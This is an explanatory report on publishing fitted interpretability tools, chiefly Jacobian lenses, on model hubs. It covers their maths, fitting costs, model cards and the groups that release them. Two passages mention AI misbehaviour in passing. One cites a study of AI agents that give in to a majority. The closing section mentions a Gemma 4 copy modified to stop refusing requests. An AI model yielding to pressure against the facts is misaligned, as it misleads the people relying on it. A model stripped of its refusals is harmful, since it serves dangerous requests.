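# Publishing fitted interpretability tools on model hubs: lenses, their model cards and their reuse by others

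## Background: lenses, probes, model hubs and model cards

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model as it turns input text into output text. Much of it depends on fitted tools. A fitted tool is a file of numbers, computed for one particular model, that researchers can use to read the model's activations, the long vectors it produces as it processes text. Researchers publish these files on model hubs, the public sites that also store the models, and other people download them and draw conclusions from the readings.

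In the community article *J-Space* (2026), a user describes giving Google's open model gemma-3-4b-pt the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and examining how its 34 layers processed it. The user downloaded a tool called a Jacobian lens from the Hugging Face hub, where Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of open models, had published one already fitted to this model. The word "spiders" appeared in the lens's readout at layer 21 and ranked first in the model's vocabulary at layers 22 to 24. By layer 25, "legs" and "claws" had overtaken it. Neither the prompt nor its natural continuation, "eight legs", contains the word "spiders". Neuronpedia found the same word ranked first when it gave a similar question to a Qwen model, one of a family of open models from China.

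The obvious interpretation is that the model gets from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, and it may well be right. But the evidence for it depends on a file that someone else computed from texts that someone else chose, and a reader can't tell from the word "spiders" alone how good that file is.

### What there is to read

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, describes the vector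 as a shared memory. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than the token at that position, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

To get that prediction, the model normalises the last vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model does this only for the final vector, so the intermediate vectors have no built-in translation into words. A reading such as "spiders at layer 22" is an attempt to provide that translation for a single layer and position.

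### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is the logit lens, which requires no fitting and applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector as if the remaining layers did nothing. If $h$ is the vector and $W_U$ the unembedding, the readout is $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$. On the spider sentence it partly worked: "spider" and "legs" became visible after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. However, the logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept in the same coordinates as the last layer, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far the lens's average distribution over tokens departs from the model's own. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed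 by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction before the unembedding, giving $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Ah+b)$, with a separate matrix $A$ and offset $b$ for every layer. Belrose and colleagues train $A$ and $b$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training uses unlabeled text and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Like the logit lens, the tuned lens turns a vector into a ranked vocabulary, but with far less bias. However, if the model is going to answer "eight", training treats "spiders" at layer 22 as an error and pushes the lens to show "eight" as early as the vector allows. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate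 steps even more than the logit lens does.

The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer, but its maker computes the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it towards a target. The matrix gives the effect, averaged over many contexts, that a small change to the vector at that layer has on the last layer, at the same position and later ones. Multiplying a vector by this matrix and then applying the unembedding gives a list of words that the vector disposes the model to use now or later. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that replacing the matrix with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count to five, the Jacobian lens readout included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the model's input or output.

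The method has known limitations. Its readouts are single tokens, so a concept that the vocabulary splits into several tokens appears only as a fragment. Early layers give mostly noise, and late layers show only the model's upcoming output. For Sonnet 4.5, Barez and colleagues place the informative layers at roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth.

A probe has a much narrower purpose than a lens. It is a small classifier that scores the vector for one property a researcher chose beforehand, such as whether the text is in Spanish. Fitting it requires labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the vector, but the model may never use it, and a flexible enough probe can learn to do well on almost any task. Researchers therefore sometimes train a second probe on random labels and count only the difference in accuracy between the two.

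Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. This gives a short list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one and write a label. An SAE can pick up things that have no one-word name, which a Jacobian lens will miss, but it takes a good deal more work to fit and evaluate.

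All the tools described here except the logit lens require fitting, and the fitted numbers depend on the texts used as well as on the model. Fitting a Jacobian lens requires the model's weights and many backward passes, which compute derivatives. For a large model, this is more than a laptop can handle. Sharing a fitted lens makes sense because it takes so much computation to produce and then works on any prompt. *J-Space* describes such a file as "expensive enough to share, generic enough to reuse".

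### What a hub repository holds

Hugging Face runs the model hub most important to this report. The hub stores every model in a Git repository, a folder whose history is tracked with the version-control system programmers use for code, according to Hugging Face's *Repositories*. Every saved state has an identifier, called its revision. A download fetches the latest state of the main branch unless the user asks for another, according to *Download files from the Hub*, also by Hugging Face. Two people who run the same code a few months apart can therefore get different files under the same name, and neither will notice unless they recorded the revision.

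The repository's front page is its model card, a text file named README.md. It starts with a metadata block, a few lines in a fixed format that the hub's software uses for search filters, licence labels and links to datasets. Below that is free text for people. Either part can be filled in without the other. For example, the card for *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* has a table giving the corpus, the 1,000 fitting prompts, the nine layers covered and the length of the passages. Above this text, the hub displays a warning that the metadata is empty or missing, so its filters have no metadata to use for that lens.

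Hugging Face recommends model cards in its beginner course but does not require them, and some tools have been published without one. A file listing of Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small__res_fs49152-jb*, an SAE for GPT-2 small, showed 302 megabytes of weights, a second data file, a configuration file of about one kilobyte and no README. A listing of EleutherAI's *tuned-lens* showed 9.59 gigabytes of files and no README.

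A missing card is a bigger problem for a lens than for a model, because a lens cannot do anything by itself. Someone who downloads a language model can run it and see what it writes. A Jacobian lens is a stack of matrices, and the model it was made for must supply both the vector it multiplies and the unembedding that follows. The usage example in *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, loads the model, then the lens, and passes one to the other. The card of *jspace lenses*, a set of lenses for five open models, states that users also need the Gemma model and must accept its licence separately.

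The hub has no suitable term for the relationship between a lens and the model it was fitted to. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documents a `base_model` field, where an uploader can name the model a repository derives from, and four kinds of derivation: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. All four describe another model that one could run, so none applies to a lens, though a lens maker can still fill in the field.

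### Where model cards come from

The gap predates the hub's metadata. Model cards grew out of work in 2018 on documenting things other than fitted interpretability tools.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote a long series of questions for dataset makers. Several cover whether the data are a sample, what larger set they came from, and how they were sampled. One aim was to let researchers without access to a dataset reconstruct it from the sheet. They also made clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

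Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group that again included Gebru, proposed a similar record for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. The group worried mainly about models' effects on people. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned faces, and the public found out only after companies had put the systems to use. The card therefore centres on performance broken down by group, and the two worked examples are a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The group expected makers to leave the training data section thin, and wrote in the template that it "may not be possible to provide in practice". Hugging Face later drew on this and related work for its own card template.

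These priorities make sense for a smile detector, because anyone with the photograph can see whether the person is smiling. A lens is harder to check. Nobody knows independently which word should rank first at layer 22, so a faulty lens can keep producing sensible-looking words. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* got the conventions wrong four times, including whether "layer 20" means the vector entering that block or leaving it. Every wrong version returned plausible numbers, and only comparison with a lens that someone else had published revealed the errors.

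A lens's card needs to identify the texts used to fit it, the exact model and the numbering of layers. People can often use a language model without knowing its training data, but a Jacobian lens is an average over texts, so the texts are part of the definition of what it measures. The same is true of the model and the layer numbering. Users need this information before they use the lens, but the 2018 model card template treats some of it as optional and has no heading for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues intended their sections to be adapted, so lens makers can add what is missing, but nothing in the template prompts them to. *EvalCards* (2025) makes a similar complaint about reporting evaluations of general-purpose AI, which the original guidance predates. The electronics datasheet, with its operating conditions and test results, looks like a closer precedent for a lens card.

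### Using, rebuilding and checking

How much a model card must contain depends on what its reader wants to do. Most readers want to use the tool, which requires the file, the model and code that applies the file to the model as the maker intended. The spider reading was one example of this kind of use. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is another. The researchers took an existing lens for the base version of Olmo 3 7B and applied it, without refitting, at three layers of that version and of three further-trained versions.

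Rebuilding a lens means recomputing its file from the description and comparing the result with the original file. This depends on knowing the fitting texts, the length of the passages, the stopping rule and the code version. For the Gemma lens in the spider example, Neuronpedia published the dataset, the settings and the exact command, and *J-Space* reports that there were 616 passages. Outsiders can't rebuild the lenses in Anthropic's own paper because the fitting corpus and Claude's weights are both private. A successful rebuild shows that the file matches its maker's description, but it doesn't show that the readings mean anything, since a badly designed lens can be rebuilt just as exactly as a good one.

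A finding can often be checked without rebuilding the lens. The claim about spiders is that the model uses the concept on the way to its answer, and the direct test is to change the concept and see whether the answer changes. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for the "ant" component, the answer went from 8 to 6. *J-Space* reports only the lens readings for Gemma, but anyone could run the swap on Gemma with the same downloaded file.

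Lens repositories mostly lack the details needed to check a study's results, because those details belong to the study and not to the tool. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that give in to a majority, uses several rules to track an entity such as a university. It takes the first token of each content word in the entity's name, skips words of fewer than three letters, uses the best rank among the remaining tokens, and discards any token that two entities share. Someone with the same lens but a different rule could report different ranks.

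The same study also mixes the three activities. For its Qwen and Llama models, the team used Neuronpedia's files and recorded the revision. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens was for the base model, but the agents ran on the instruction-tuned one, so the team fitted its own lens from 100 passages. Before relying on this lens, the researchers checked their fitting code against the reference code on a shared model, and the two agreed to within $10^{-8}$. They also kept the base-model lens as a second readout to help check the finding itself, since an effect that appears under only one of the lenses may come from the lens.

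## How a lens is fitted and saved

Fitting a Jacobian lens, as *Silent Dissent* did for Gemma, means taking a very large number of measurements on a trained model and averaging them. The model's weights don't change. The maker decides what to measure, which texts to use, and how to take the average, though the choice of average is less obvious than it sounds.

### What the matrix measures

A small change to the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. At the last layer, it shifts the vector $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If the change is small enough, the shift at each position equals the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. For vectors of $d$ numbers, the Jacobian is a $d \times d$ matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and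 column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of the final vector changes with number $j$ of the earlier one.

Such a Jacobian belongs to one prompt and one pair of positions. The layers are not linear, so the same nudge has a different effect in another text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues treat a single-prompt Jacobian as a mixture of the model's general disposition to voice a concept and the use that the concept happens to have in that prompt. They want only the general part, so they average:

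$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The readout for an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The derivatives in $J_\ell$ describe the effects of small changes to the activation, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$, as if the same derivatives held for a large change. Calculus doesn't guarantee that this works, so the evidence for the lens has to come from tests of its readings.

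### From a prompt to a matrix

Computing every derivative separately, for every pair of positions, would take far too long. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, gives the derivative of a single number with respect to everything that went into it. The trick is to choose that number well. Following the pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published, the fit goes like this:

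1. Run a prompt of 128 tokens through the model and keep the vectors at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate $i$ of the vector at the target layer, the late layer towards which the lens measures effects. Add up that coordinate over all positions in the prompt and backpropagate from the sum. This single backward pass gives the derivative of the sum with respect to every vector at every earlier layer.
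3. At each layer, average these derivatives over the positions. The result is row $i$ of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat for the other coordinates until every row is complete.
5. Repeat for the other prompts, and average the matrices over prompts.

The sum in step 2 includes positions before $t$, which the formula leaves out. These extra terms don't change the result, because position $t$ cannot affect earlier positions in this kind of transformer, so their derivatives are zero. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a check that found no leak to earlier positions. The shortcut also agreed with a brute-force Jacobian to within $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

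*JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a Mac, carries out step 3 by adding a vector of zeros to all positions of a layer at once and differentiating with respect to that vector. The backward pass that computes the derivatives therefore also sums them over starting positions. Its maker checked the derivatives against the measured effect of shifting the activations slightly and rerunning the model, and the two differed by 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. For the largest model, Gemma-2-9b, the shift had to be ten times as large as for the others, because at the smaller size rounding errors alone produced a discrepancy of 7 per cent.

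The formula uses the last layer as its target, but Gurnee and colleagues used the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they had noticed that the last block sometimes added noisy words to the readout. The matrix at the target layer is the identity, since a change made there has no further layers to pass through.

### A model with two words

A toy model with two-number vectors and a two-word vocabulary is enough to show what averaging does. Let the unembedding row for "Paris" be $(1, 0)$ and the row for "France" be $(0, 1)$, so that the first number of a final vector is the score for Paris and the second is the score for France. Suppose the corpus has two kinds of context in equal parts. In the first, perhaps questions about countries, the remaining layers convert Paris into a push towards France. In the other they leave the vector alone. The Jacobians are

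$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation to read is $(1, 0.2)$, mostly Paris.

| Matrix applied | Score for Paris | Score for France | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 1.0 | 2.2 | France |
| $B$ alone | 1.0 | 0.2 | Paris |
| Average of $A$ and $B$ | 1.0 | 1.2 | France |

A plain normalisation divides both scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Because $B$ is the identity matrix, the row for $B$ alone is also what the logit lens would give.

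Suppose the activation comes from a prompt of the kind $B$ describes. The model is about to output "Paris", but the lens ranks "France" first. The lens is working as designed, since it gives the word that this vector favours on average over the corpus, but a user would be wrong to take "France" as a fact about this prompt.

The lens's reading also depends on the mix of texts. If a share $p$ of the contexts behave like $A$, the score for France is $2p + 0.2$, and France scores higher than Paris when $p$ exceeds 0.4. A corpus with slightly fewer questions about countries would have reversed the lens's ranking of the two.

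Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If $B$ were replaced with contexts in which Paris suppresses France as strongly as it promotes France in $A$, the 2 in the matrix would become $-2$ and the average would be the identity. The lens would then give Paris 1.0 and France 0.2, which would not show that the vector influences France in every context in the corpus.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive. They start from the point that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it, and in four open models they plotted the two against each other to demonstrate the difference. For a direction $v$ of length one, they split the strength of the averaged response into three factors:

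$$\|J v\| = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect in individual contexts. The two $\rho$ factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the effect is left after averaging. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is near 1 if the effect points the same way at all later positions, and $\rho_c$ is near 1 if it points the same way in all contexts. Ostrow and colleagues give document topic as an example of something steady across positions, and word type as an example of something that changes quickly. In the toy model, the Paris direction has a $\rho_c$ of 0.87 when the corpus mixes $A$ and $B$. With the two opposed kinds of context, $\rho_c$ drops to 0.45, although the individual effects are larger. So a concept that the model uses heavily, but differently each time, can be faint in a Jacobian lens.

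### Sums, averages and weights

The expectation over $t$ and $t'$ in the formula leaves open how to weight the pairs. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, the first position can affect $T$ positions, counting itself, while the last can affect only one. The README of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, settles the matter: the code sums the effects over target positions and then averages over source positions. Writing $K_{t,t'}$ for the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$, each prompt contributes

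$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t} K_{t,t'}.$$

Every pair has the same weight here. Averaging over all pairs would divide the same double sum by $T(T+1)/2$ instead of $T$, which multiplies the whole matrix by $2/(T+1)$. *JLence* uses this version, and its maker checks that the matrix at the last layer has exactly $2/(S+1)$ on its diagonal, where $S$ is the length of the text. For 128 tokens that is about 0.016, compared with 1 in the code's version. Both versions give the same readings, because the normalisation before the unembedding removes any constant factor.

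Someone who read the formula differently might average over the targets separately for each source position:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{t'\ge t} K_{t,t'}$$

This weighting produces a different lens, which can't be converted into the other version by rescaling. In a 128-token prompt, the last position's effect on itself now counts 128 times as much as any single effect of the first position. The effects of positions on themselves rise from 1.6 per cent of the total weight to 4.2 per cent. The residual stream carries much of the vector directly in these cases, so this lens should be somewhat closer to the logit lens.

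Ostrow and colleagues define the lens in yet another way, as an average over a fixed number of later positions, starting with the next token. The matrix in their equations therefore differs slightly from the one in the hub files, but their conclusions probably still apply to those files.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the reference code leaves the first 16 positions of each prompt out of the average. These positions act as attention sinks, which draw attention regardless of content, and their vectors have unusual statistics. The pseudocode omits this step. The Olmo lens skips only the first four positions, but it also skips the last one, whose sum has only one term, which is close to the identity.

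Prompt length can also affect the lens. The Olmo lens averages within each prompt and then across prompts, because pooling all positions would give long prompts more weight. But the sum over targets has more terms in longer passages, so they can still produce larger matrices and weigh more in the final mean. This length effect disappears if every passage has 128 tokens.

The code is therefore a better definition of the lens than the formula. For example, Davide and Collovà (2026) ran Anthropic's code for their study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, but the reading formula they print in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* leaves out the normalisation.

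### What a fit costs

Minerva-7B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a fit takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt. That makes 409,600 passes for 100 prompts, a usable number according to the README, and 4.1 million for the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used. The code handles several coordinates at once by feeding the model copies of the same prompt, each with a different coordinate to differentiate. With 32 copies, each prompt takes 128 passes. Each pass does 32 times the work, so this saves time only by keeping the processor busy.

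Fitting extra layers takes little more compute, because a backward pass that reaches an early layer has already gone through all the later ones. The compute needed therefore depends mainly on the earliest layer in the file. Memory can be the tighter limit, because the results of the forward pass must stay in memory until the last coordinate is done. According to *JLence*, 512-token texts are too much for a nine-billion-parameter model on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Using far less text than a full fit requires, its maker computed all the matrices in about 90 seconds for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and about 20 minutes for one of nine billion.

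*Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs only one forward pass over some calibration text and a simple regression per layer to prepare. Each reading then takes more computation than with a fitted lens, because it runs the activation through the remaining layers again, whereas the lens needs one matrix multiplication. Fitting the Jacobian lens took 18 times as long as calibrating the alternative and reading all the test sequences in one comparison, and 44 times as long in another. The paper estimates that the lens takes less computation overall only after about $Pd/(L+1)$ sequences are read at every layer, where $P$ is the number of prompts, $d$ the model's hidden dimension and $L$ the number of layers. With 100 prompts and Minerva's dimensions, that is about 12,400 sequences. The estimate doesn't apply to someone who downloads a finished lens, since they don't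 have to fit it.

Multiplying a Jacobian by one fixed direction takes one backward pass, instead of the thousands needed to compute the full matrix. The Olmo repository uses this method to track the model through training. It stores the results for the same 32 random directions at each of 24 checkpoints, and has full matrices only for the final model. The stored results can be used to measure how much the lens has changed, but not to turn an activation into a ranked list of words.

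*jspace lenses* also uses random directions, but to estimate the full matrix. If $r$ is a vector of random signs, $r r^\top$ equals the identity on average, so $r r^\top J$, which takes one backward pass to compute, equals $J$ on average. The Qwen2.5-7B file lists 32 such directions and 1,000 prompts, whereas an exact fit would need 3,584 passes per prompt. Using random directions adds error that an exact fit on the same prompts doesn't have. If the maker drew new directions for every prompt, this error would be at least a third of the matrix's overall size. It has very little effect on the score of any one word, because it spreads over thousands of directions.

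### Saving, resuming and merging

A short script is enough to fit a lens, and the card of another Hugging Face repository named *jacobian lens* includes a complete one. The script loads the model in a 16-bit number format, takes 100 passages from WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), and cuts each to 128 tokens. It then calls the `fit` function with 32 coordinates per pass and saves the result.

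The saved file holds one $d \times d$ matrix per layer and usually a few items of metadata. Its size follows from the model's dimensions:

$$4096 \times 4096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \times 31 \text{ layers} \approx 1.04 \text{ GB}$$

This is exactly the size that Davide and Collovà report for their Minerva-7B lens. The model has 32 layers, so the match suggests that the file stores 16-bit numbers and leaves out the matrix for the last layer, which would be the identity. At the same precision, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes. Davide and Collovà used 100 prompts, but 1,000 would have produced a file of the same size, so the file size doesn't show how much text was used to fit a lens.

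Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since proposed a refinement, the J++-lens, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights. Clusters with incoherent readouts get little or negative weight. It also changes the backward pass to keep noise from building up. To set the weights, the maker needs labelled examples, which the original method did not require. These are tasks with a known intermediate step, such as a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. The result is again one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, applied in the same way, so the file needs a note saying which kind of lens it contains.

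A fit can run for hours, so the `fit` function accepts a path for saving its progress. This saved state is also called a checkpoint, but it contains a half-finished lens and no model weights. It only has to hold the running average and the number of prompts so far, which are enough to continue the average. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used the running average to judge whether the fit had settled. After 1,000 prompts, its relative shift was at most 0.016 for Huginn, a model that passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly, and about 0.005 for a Qwen model. These shifts are small partly because the thousandth prompt counts for only a thousandth of the average, whatever it contains.

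The same property lets several machines share the work. The README recommends running `fit` on separate portions of the corpus and joining the results with a `merge` function. If one machine has processed $n_1$ prompts and another $n_2$, the lens for the whole corpus is

$$J = \frac{n_1 J_1 + n_2 J_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and, rounding aside, it equals the lens that one machine would have produced alone. This depends on the average being a mean. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the median, which is less sensitive to the occasional prompt with an enormous Jacobian. But the median of two halves doesn't give the median of the whole, so a maker would have to keep the matrices of all prompts. For Minerva-7B and 1,000 prompts, that is about a terabyte.

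Lenses that are merged must match in everything except the prompts they were fitted on. Matrices of the same shape can be averaged even if they come from different target layers, and the result would look like an ordinary lens. Their scales must also match, although a constant factor doesn't affect a lens's readings. At 128 tokens, a lens that sums over targets is about 65 times as large as one that averages over all pairs, so it would dominate the merged lens.

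### Tools that need training

The matrices and offsets of a tuned lens come from gradient descent: its makers start with a guess, measure the error, adjust the numbers to reduce it, and repeat. Written out, the objective of Belrose and colleagues is

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))\big)\Big]$$

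Here $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's final distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lens's distribution equals $p_{\text{final}}$ and grows as the two differ more. The full training uses about 65 million tokens, roughly 500 times as many as a Jacobian lens fitted on 1,000 short prompts. But each token takes much less compute, because the training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ and doesn't need to backpropagate through the model's layers.

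If a layer contains a signal that always accompanies the answer "eight" but has no influence on it, the tuned lens can use that signal to predict the answer. The Jacobian lens gives it no weight, because changing the signal changes nothing downstream. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. The offset is the same for every activation, so at those layers the lens was predicting the next word while practically ignoring its input.

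Probes take far less compute to fit than lenses, provided that someone has the labels. Davide and Collovà fitted one to tell prompts with a false premise from prompts with a true one. They wrote 640 prompts from 64 facts, pairing every false statement with a true counterpart, and trained a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation. As part of the fit, they chose a layer by testing on facts the probe had not seen in training. They report that the regression took seconds on an ordinary processor, while the lens took hours on a GPU. A probe for one layer of Minerva-7B has 4,096 weights and an offset, which take up a few kilobytes.

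A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it needs a long training run over stored activations, in which the maker has to balance accurate rebuilding against a small number of active features. The resulting file is large even for a single place in the model. Neuronpedia's autoencoder for GPT-2 small takes up 302 megabytes because it holds two matrices of 768 by 49,152 numbers, at four bytes per number, one to compute the features and one to rebuild the activation. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same activations can learn partly different features and will list them in a different order. Feature 1,234 in one file therefore has no particular relation to feature 1,234 in another, and labels written for one file's features are valid only for that file. Each row of a Jacobian lens, however, corresponds to a fixed coordinate of the model, so a second fit with the same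 prompts and settings should give the same matrices apart from rounding.

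## Who publishes fitted tools, and how they are hosted and licensed

Sharing a Jacobian lens mostly saves other people computing time, while sharing a sparse autoencoder also gives them a common set of features to discuss. Either way, someone has to pay for the computing needed to fit the tool, put the file online and choose its license.

### Model developers

The largest releases come from companies that built the models. Google DeepMind started with Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company trained more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The total is over 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately. The work took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations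 filled about 20 pebibytes. Few university groups have the resources for this, and the team released the weights mainly because training them required so much computation and storage.

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out on 19 December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) puts the stored data at about 110 petabytes and the trained parameters at over a trillion, more than twenty times as many as the five models combined. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Besides autoencoders, which reconstruct a single vector, the suite contains transcoders, which imitate the computation of one part of a layer, and tools that span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list every combination of layer, dictionary size and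 sparsity. For a few combinations, they also released copies trained from different random starting points, so users can see how much the features depend on the start.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with a separate autoencoder for every layer and usually two versions of each, for a total of 544 autoencoders. The widest set for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 26 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. The team uses its autoencoders to fix models as well as to study them. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the reply stayed in English.

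Other developers have released much less. Researchers at Meta published transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to accompany a single paper (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025, *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*). OpenAI has released an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and material on small models that it trained to be interpretable. People outside Ai2 made the autoencoders for its Olmo 3 models, including *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*.

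In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. Judging by the names listed, five came from the model's own developer: two from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. This share is only a rough guide, because the list is incomplete (it omits Meta's transcoders) and a few entries are interfaces or benchmarks. Even the big suites came out well after their models. Gemma 3's tools came nine months after the model, and Qwen3's came more than a year after the first Qwen3 models. Anyone who wants to examine a new model in its first weeks will usually have to use an outsider's tool or fit their own.

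### Authors of a method

EleutherAI, the research group behind the tuned lens, gives away fitted lenses along with the code. In 2023, tuned lenses were available under a different account, AlignmentResearch, in a Space, which is a hub repository that runs a demo. Contributors kept one folder there for each model, including GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA-7B. Each folder held the lens parameters and a small configuration file. The repository under EleutherAI's own name dates from November 2025.

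Anthropic released the code for fitting Jacobian lenses in the *jacobian-lens* repository, along with two collections of synthetic prompts, one for repeating the paper's experiments and one for evaluating lenses. The repository doesn't include fitted lenses, model weights or texts for fitting. Outsiders couldn't use lenses for Claude, because Claude's weights are private.

Anthropic did publish weights for an earlier method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 7 May 2026) introduced a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation closely matches the original. The explanations usually get the general theme right, but they can contain false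 details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the prompt.

The group released trained pairs for open models in a hub collection, *NLA Models*, under one author's personal account, kitft. The collection lists eight files: a pair each for Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama pair has about 118 billion parameters. Code alone would have helped few people, because fitting a pair means training two language models with reinforcement learning. Demand seems to depend on model size. The collection page showed about 2,450 downloads for the model that describes Qwen's activations and 90 for its Llama counterpart.

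### Neuronpedia as a shared host

Neuronpedia supplied the pre-fitted Jacobian lenses that Anthropic's repository lacked. On 10 July 2026, four days after launching the lens on its site, it offered them for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B. It also asked for contributions, especially for larger models and for model families it didn't yet cover.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The lens files are on Hugging Face, but visitors to Neuronpedia can apply a lens in the browser without downloading anything. The software behind those pages was private until Lin released it as open source on 31 August 2026, announcing the release in *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026).

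A shared host makes models easier to compare because the same code produced all the lenses. But a mistake in the common recipe would affect every file, so agreement between two Neuronpedia lenses would not rule one out.

Others have built on the collection. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, by ktangri, provides a chat page that loads Neuronpedia's lenses and displays the readout for each reply. Users can change a setting to add compatible lenses from any other hub repository. A script fits a new lens, writes its catalogue entry and uploads the result, so publishing a lens takes little more effort than fitting one.

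### Individuals

Most releases by individuals cover models missing from the shared collection. One user fitted a lens for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B overnight on an Apple laptop, using 40 prompts that took about nine minutes each. Another made one for a copy of Gemma 4 that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. *prabodha-lenses* contains lenses for six open models and accompanies a library for steering those models by changing their activations to influence the output.

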